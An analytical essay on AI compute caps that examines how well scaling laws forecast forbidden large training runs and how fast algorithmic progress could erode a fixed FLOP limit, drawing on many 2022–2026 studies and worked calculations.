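On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). These would limit capability itself, so they would cover every route to a more capable model, including inference and distillation. But regulators would still lack a reliable way to predict before a training run whether the resulting model would exceed the limit.

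The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Larsen and Dean's plan, proposes in Plan A to pause software progress from about 2030 while letting the world's computing power keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so AI could advance much faster if the agreement collapsed. A training cap that left research unrestricted would create a similar danger, because developers could apply years of algorithmic improvements in the first large run after the cap ended.

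## Can small training runs stand in for a forbidden large one?

When weapons laboratories could no longer explode a device, they calculated what it would do. AI developers already do something similar before an expensive training run. They train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to forecast how a much larger model would perform. A compute cap would leave the small runs legal, so developers could still forecast the performance of models they were not allowed to train.

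### Forecasting a run with 1,000 times the compute

Most scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token in text it has not seen. The model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A model with a loss of 1.89 has a perplexity of e^1.89 ≈ 6.6, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.6 equally likely tokens.

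The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast the terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

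Researchers find the five constants by training models of many sizes on different amounts of data and choosing the values that best match the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose a developer has found the same values from small runs, the largest of which is in the table, and wants to know what a run with 1,000 times the compute of that one would achieve. The larger run has 25 times the parameters and 40 times the data, which is close to the optimal proportions under the fit, and it would exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

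| | Largest small run | Forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 4 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 80 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.69 + 0.22 + 0.36 = 2.27 | 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.13 = 1.89 |

For models with the best proportions, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.154, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). With 1,000 times the compute, it should shrink to about 35% of its earlier value, which matches the fall from 0.58 to 0.20 in the table.

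Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a forecast has to be very accurate to be useful. Near a loss of 1.89, a 1% error in the forecast is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of almost two.

### How well have forecasts of loss worked?

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results of more than 400 smaller models in three different ways. All three implied that Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model DeepMind had recently trained, was far too large for the compute it had used. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. This is good evidence that small runs can identify a better way to use a large compute budget, but weaker evidence that they can forecast an exact loss, since there were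 only two large runs to compare.

An earlier scaling law had led several companies to build models too large for their data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's training schedules and noted that many of its models were very small.

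OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast two results before it had finished training GPT-4, the model's loss on OpenAI's own code and how often it would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. OpenAI reported that both forecasts were accurate, but it gave no numerical errors and withheld the model's size, data and training compute, so outsiders could not check. The programming forecast also needed problems that every small model solved at least occasionally, and it left out the 15 hardest. The method therefore cannot forecast abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones that would worry a regulator most.

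The standard formula extrapolates less far than OpenAI's success might suggest. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted it to the smaller runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found that it predicted the larger ones poorly. In new experiments, it worked for runs with up to about 20 times the compute of those it was fitted to, but deteriorated quickly at 100 times and beyond. By that standard, the 1,000-fold forecast in the table is unreliable.

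Li and Maddison did better with a simplified mathematical model of the training process itself, which made good predictions at 1,000 times the compute. However, their largest run used only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the proposed cap, and the method may not work over a 1,000-fold increase in compute among larger models.

Some failures come from testing too few settings in the small runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as how far each training step changes the parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 256, they found one that correctly predicted the loss of a model that took 64 times as much compute as the largest one they had fitted. Small errors grew at still larger scales. Fits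 to different samples of runs agreed closely near the data but gave widely different values of E, which makes up most of the loss in a very large model.

### Reinforcement learning and particular tasks

Forecasts are harder for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the problem. They measured the share of mathematics problems that a model solved, called its pass rate, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

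pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose two training methods both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have a steepness of 1. Method A has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while method B has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 4,000. After 1,000 hours A leads by 0.40 to 0.36, but after 16,000 hours B leads by 0.54 to 0.49. Khatri and colleagues saw the ranking of real methods reverse in this way, so a developer who picks the method that leads after a short run may choose the wrong one. They recommend fitting the whole curve to each method's early results and comparing the ceilings.

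That works only if early results show the level at which performance will plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears late, beyond the reach of most researchers' budgets. Khatri and colleagues made their main forecasts from the first part of a long run, not from smaller models, so a developer copying them would have to begin the forbidden run to forecast its outcome. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to what a developer under a cap would need, because it fits a single law to both pre-training and reinforcement learning. But the models used to fit that law had only 20 million to 680 million parameters, and according to the paper, errors may be larger beyond that range.

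It is also hard to predict how well a model will do a particular task, even when its loss is known. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) surveyed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It predicted scores on several popular tests directly from the training budget and found that this extrapolated better than predicting the loss first. It used models with up to 17 billion parameters, but its simplest law kept the ratio of data to model size fixed.

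*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also uses the early part of a run to predict the end, and compares several methods on the same tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a forecast from loss missed the final score by 9.4 percentage points, while a measure based on expert solutions to the same task missed by only 0.3. Loss was the better predictor on another test, SocialIQA. The table compares the forecasts that came with a known increase in compute or training length.

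| What researchers forecast | Increase | How close the forecast came |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size for Gopher's compute | About 190 times | A model near that size beat Gopher; no figure for the error in loss |
| GPT-4's loss | About 10,000 times | Accurate, according to OpenAI; no figure |
| GPT-4's success at programming problems | About 1,000 times | Accurate for most groups of problems; no figure |
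| Loss of small models, standard formula | About 1,000 times | Average error 11 times as large as on the fitted runs |
| Loss of small models, Li and Maddison's method | About 1,000 times | Average error no larger than on the fitted runs |
| Mathematics pass rate in reinforcement learning | 2 to 2.8 times | Close; the fitted ceiling varied by about ±0.02 between repeated runs |
| Scores on four language tests, from loss | 18 times | Off by 1 to 11 percentage points |
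| The same scores, from expert solutions | 18 times | Off by 0.3 to 4 percentage points |

Developers have been quickly expanding the reinforcement learning stage of training. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. Published forecasts have been tested only over much smaller increases.

### Comparison with weapons codes

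Scaling laws and weapons codes both depend on numbers that researchers adjust to match past results, and both become less reliable further from those results. But a small training run is a better model of a large one than a laboratory experiment is of a nuclear explosion. Developers can run much the same program with fewer parameters and less data, whereas a legal weapons experiment must leave out the self-sustaining chain reaction. This helps explain how OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with a tiny fraction of its compute.

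A weapons code contains a great deal of established physics and calculates in detail how a particular device behaves, whereas the standard scaling law has five fitted constants and predicts only a model's average loss. Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, especially if they trained on different data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a very poor loss on ordinary English.

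A fitted law can also go out of date when methods change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. The models' loss on a fixed set of code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. This trend over time reflects both more compute and better methods, so it does not refute any scaling law. But extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the recent rate of progress by a factor of about seven.

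### Who would have the best records?

Developers with records of past frontier runs would have an advantage under a cap, as states with large archives of test data do under a test ban. These developers know how loss related to abilities in their largest models, which forecasts failed, and what went wrong during training. Much of this is private, though *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses that Cotra and Denain analysed. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the losses would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but decided that shared safety measures were more important.

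Developers with records of past large training runs would probably have a smaller advantage than states with records of past nuclear tests. Training records lose value as developers change their methods and data, while the weapons in a stockpile still resemble designs that states tested decades ago. Newcomers can also generate useful data with little compute. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million parameters in under an hour on a single chip. Many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP are already public, so outsiders can study how large models behave without training one.

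A developer doesn't need forecasts for models below the cap, because it can train and test them. Private records would be most valuable to a company planning for the cap to end or rise. The old models, which a company could use for distillation, are probably a greater advantage than the records.

### A forecast does not produce the model

The comparison with test bans fails here because a training run produces the model itself as well as information. A nuclear test produces only information, so a state that cancels one can still build the weapon, though with less confidence that it will work.

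In the worked example, the developer learns that the forbidden model would have a loss of about 1.89, but not the values of its 100 billion parameters. Nobody knows how to calculate those values except by training. Even a perfect forecast would leave the developer without a model to sell, use for research or copy.

A forecast can be a fairly complete substitute for a large run when the purpose is to learn what the run would achieve, but it can't produce the model. If a cap is meant to prevent a particular kind of model from existing, forecasting alone has a displacement rate of about zero.

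The difference also makes a single violation more serious for AI training than for nuclear testing. A developer that secretly completes one large run has a finished model, which it can copy as often as its computers allow, whereas a state that secretly explodes one device gains some data but still has to build its weapons one at a time.

A lack of information can stop production too, because military leaders may refuse to deploy an unfamiliar warhead that nobody has tested.

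### What small runs can still do

Small runs are most useful for choosing between methods. Lourie and colleagues demonstrated this by studying where in a network to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a steady range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They compared the two options in more than 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters. The now-standard design was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tried. However, one way of extrapolating the results predicted that the other design would do better at much larger, untested sizes.

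Developers could also use small runs to prepare for a large one after the cap ends. They already have to work this way because, as OpenAI explained in its report on GPT-4, adjusting a very large run by trial and error isn't feasible. This preparation would increase the risk of a sudden jump in capability if an agreement collapsed. But the longer the cap had lasted, the further developers would have to extrapolate from their recent runs.

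Developers can also use what they learn from small runs to improve the largest models they are still allowed to train. Chinchilla beat Gopher without using more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a model with the best ratio of parameters to training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. This is real displacement because developers get a better model, not just a forecast of one.

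Post-training adds further gains. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared publicly released reasoning models built on pre-trained models with the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose at about half the rate of the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the result also held for the leading private models, which he considers far from certain. The result might not hold under a strict compute cap, because some of the gains in open models may have come from distilling stronger private models.

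Under the scaling law, a model trained at the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have roughly 2.6 times as much loss above E as one trained by the same methods with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest runs of 2025. To match the larger model's loss without breaking the cap, developers would need methods that use compute about 500 times more efficiently.

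## How fast does the compute needed for a given AI capability fall?

The main published estimates of algorithmic progress imply that efficiency multiplies by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, developers could take anywhere from about 18 months to nearly six years to find methods 500 times more efficient.

### Two ways to measure it

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who worked on several of these estimates, described the two main methods in a February 2026 essay. Both require each model's training compute, capability and release date.

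With the simpler method, researchers pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line through those models' compute over time. Suppose the first model to reach a certain test score used 10²⁵ FLOP, another matched it a year later with 2 × 10²⁴, and a third did so the year after with 4 × 10²³. Each used a fifth as much compute as the one before, so the compute needed falls by a factor of five each year.

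Few models qualify at any one capability level, so a trend line fitted to them can be very wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He fitted a separate line for each of several capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave about 60×. For the following year he expected about 20×, with an 80% chance of between 2× and 200×. The draft treaty had used 3×.

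With the second method, researchers assume a formula that connects compute, capability and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168 across three generations of Llama. Among the most capable models of all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

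The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The result is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone. If extra compute adds little to capability, better methods must account for more of developers' progress.

### The estimates

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 study of pre-training by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the same rate using a statistical model and newer data.

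A third estimate of 3× comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), but it tracks the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of falling profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at openly released models, which many companies compete to run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3×. This estimate is relevant to how cheaply developers can use inference as a substitute, but it is weak evidence about training compute, because a model that is cheap to run may have learned from one that was very expensive to train.

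| Estimate | What it measures | Method | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute | Mainly a statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval, recalculated later) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training compute | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training compute | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
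| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Cost of inference | Statistical model of prices | 3× | Total price falls ranged from 1.7× to 31×, depending on the score |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training compute | Fitted lines | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80% interval around his forecast of 20×) |
| Ho (2026) | All training compute | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

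### Why they disagree

Developers keep the training compute of many models secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have little long-term data and fill the gaps with assumptions. The 2024 study, for instance, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores on those tests may improve faster than general ability. Ho thinks this exaggerates the rate only slightly.

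Most estimates leave out much of the progress in post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes. Ho's guess of 10× is higher than most partly because he tries to include this progress. He cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a one-off efficiency gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

Distillation makes the compute needed for a given capability appear to fall faster than it does. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ignoring the compute spent on the teacher makes this look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but some may remain in their data because developers do not always disclose distillation.

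Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with combinations of the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

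*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, is similarly sceptical. It puts the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than ten times, not counting the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. As a check, it compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The essay roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed for training, by a combined 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

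The same essay suggests that insiders may count some gains twice. One insider, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, because more chips are harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, although a training run still takes as many operations as before. Such gains save time and money but do not help a developer stay below a cap fixed in FLOP.

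These low figures have weaknesses too. A reply to the essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques used in recent Chinese models that the main study behind the essay's argument did not test. Both calculations also concern very small models and leave out post-training. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in larger runs. A rate near 2× is therefore plausible for pre-training small models with public methods, but is probably too low for leading developers. Ho's 10× is a reasonable central guess for all of training, though its range is wide.

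### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 come from inside a leading developer and do not depend on benchmarks. Loss had barely moved for almost three years before the faster fall that Cotra and Denain found from early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure.

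Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate of algorithmic progress from these figures, because the company did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the fall sped up because OpenAI, after struggling for about two years to scale up pre-training, solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use much more compute. If this is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the recent pace probably won't last. The way OpenAI measured loss could also explain part of the pattern. Its sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct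 for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

The acceleration is less visible in what the models can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, noted on 5 December that two broad capability indices show no matching break in trend. They hypothesised that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

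Loss can also miss progress that matters. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

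### How long a fixed cap would hold

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods and a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴. The capability is then out of reach by a factor of 1,000. The time until better methods close that gap is:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table also shows how long it would take to close the 500-fold gap between the cap and the largest runs of 2025. The last column gives the displacement rate for the 1,000-fold case over a ten-year cap. If methods did not improve, the cap would keep the capability out of reach for all ten years. If the compute needed fell 10× a year, developers would reach it after three years, so better methods would cancel seven of the ten years of delay, a displacement rate of 0.7.

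| Yearly factor | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 500-fold gap | Displacement rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 9 | About 0 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.37 |
| 10× | 3 | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

All of these figures assume that progress continues at the same rate under the cap. Researchers measured the rates while developers were free to train larger models every year, and developers would not have that freedom under a cap.

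The 60× figure is the least likely to apply. Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed for a capability that an earlier model already had. Developers who are catching up can often distil or study the earlier model. They can't do this if the cap prevents anyone from training the first model with a new capability. A fast rate is more plausible for capabilities that the largest existing models already have.

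Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, but they would have to do so quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, they would need to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP within three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. At 10× a year, the cap would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP over the same period, which is below the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins to monitor training.

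### Who gains from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford to train a model with an existing capability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

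A cap would change the balance between these effects. Developers could still use better methods to improve the models they train at the cap, but a company with a million chips couldn't put more compute into a single run than a much smaller rival. A 100-day run at the cap takes only about 230 H100 chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period takes about 230,000, which few companies can afford.

If methods improved 1,000-fold under the cap, the capability would arrive later than without one, but from the start anyone who had 230 such chips and knew the methods could train a model with that capability. Without a cap, a few large companies would probably have had it first. If the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, governments would then have had about three years to prepare before 230 chips were enough. Developers can slow the spread by keeping their methods secret, but this would also make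 it harder for governments to know how much a run below the cap can achieve.

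## Would algorithmic progress continue under a compute cap?

The estimates of how soon better methods would undo a cap assume that researchers keep finding those methods at the same pace as before, when the largest training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year. A cap might slow researchers down by limiting their experiments. It might also make each new method less valuable, if the methods work best in runs larger than the cap allows.

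### How much compute does a new method take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in pre-training two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The table gives five examples, with that speed expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips.

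| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
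| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100s. The draft treaty would not require governments to monitor a cluster that small. The experiments behind the transformer, the most important of the innovations, used about 1/25,000 of the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

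However, the experiments are getting larger. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the total used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.86 to 3.38), much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett therefore thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress, but that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

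The figures leave out a good deal of research. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and other researchers often use much more compute later to confirm that a method still works in large models. The catalogue also excludes post-training and whatever companies have kept secret. Innovation therefore took more compute than the figures show, perhaps much more. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

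The draft treaty limits the compute used in each training run, while Barnett counts the total for a whole paper. A project that uses 10²³ FLOP could consist of 20 runs of 5 × 10²¹, none of them large enough to need permission. Failed experiments matter less under a per-run limit because they are usually separate runs. A large-scale test of a method is harder to split up, but developers who may not train above 10²⁴ FLOP only need to know that the method works up to that size.

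A count of innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute, many because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently or divide it better among chips. These save time and money but do little for a developer limited to a fixed number of operations. If most progress comes from a few innovations, the effect of a cap depends much more on which ones it blocks than on how many.

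### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most progress comes from a few innovations. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference. For example, a newer way of encoding each word's position in a text made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer version of one of the model's mathematical functions made it 1.17 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains from four such improvements predicts a 3.4-fold combined gain, but reversing all four at once showed only a 1.3-fold gain.

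An experiment compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gain from the same invention was therefore about four times as large in a run 30 times larger.

This happens when loss falls faster with compute under one design than under the other. In the fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the extra compute an LSTM needs gives:

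transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The other large gain that depends on scale came from Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data. This gain was small in small runs but roughly tenfold in the largest ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2025, and estimated a total gain of 21,400 times over an LSTM. These two changes account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the yearly progress that other researchers measured may therefore have required no new ideas, because the transformer's lead over older designs grew as developers trained larger transformers. A cap would end that part of the trend at once.

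Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that a limit on training runs would work better than supporters had assumed, so governments would have less need to restrict research as well. It calculates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the gain from algorithmic progress would have been only 155-fold, which roughly halves the pace of progress.

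But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a millionth of the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a constant 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same calculation gives the full 21,400-fold gain, because the transformer would have had its large advantage from the start. The cap would therefore not reduce the estimated gain.

Developers can't adopt the transformer again, so the gains since they adopted it are a better guide to future progress. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 846 in the 21,400-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 25 over eight years, or about 1.5 a year. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data adds roughly another factor of 1.5 a year. Together, these factors give about 2.3 a year, and at that rate developers would need seven or eight years to close the 500-fold gap between the cap and the largest runs of 2025. This rough estimate covers only pre-training. Progress in post-training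 would shorten the time needed, as would another invention as important as the transformer.

### How strong is the evidence on scale?

The main weakness is the extrapolation. As Anson Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI, the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the conclusions about 10²³ FLOP are at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The way gains depend on scale could change over that range. In a revised version, Gundlach and colleagues lowered their estimate of the total gain for 2012–2023 from 6,930 times to 3,360. If the difference between the two designs' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They acknowledge that better training settings for LSTMs could shrink the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs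 up.

The study did not test better data experimentally, and it left out post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than a few methods that depend on scale. Some data improvements may even become less useful as scale increases. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps small training runs but eventually harms very large ones. Such a method would still be useful under a cap.

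Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce what it did. There is no good measurement of how much scale it needs, but it does not need the largest runs. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with only three to five times the proposed cap.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classified past advances by whether they help at every scale or mainly in large runs. They judged that the transformer helps mainly in large runs, as do mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. When they trained small models at two sizes, the advances classed as helping at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The others made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. The researchers concluded that restrictions on hardware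 could slow progress but not stop it.

Sanderson and colleagues also observe that researchers may discover a method in small experiments even if it only becomes valuable in large ones. This reconciles most of the evidence, including Barnett's finding that the transformer took very little compute to develop and Gundlach and colleagues' finding that it saves a great deal of compute in large runs. A cap would block relatively few discoveries, but it would limit how much developers could gain from those that are only valuable at large scale.

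A method that only works well in large runs can also be hard to recognise in small ones. Results from Sanderson and colleagues' small models would have given researchers reason to reject some advances that later proved important. Small runs also often overstate how well a method will work in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

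### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

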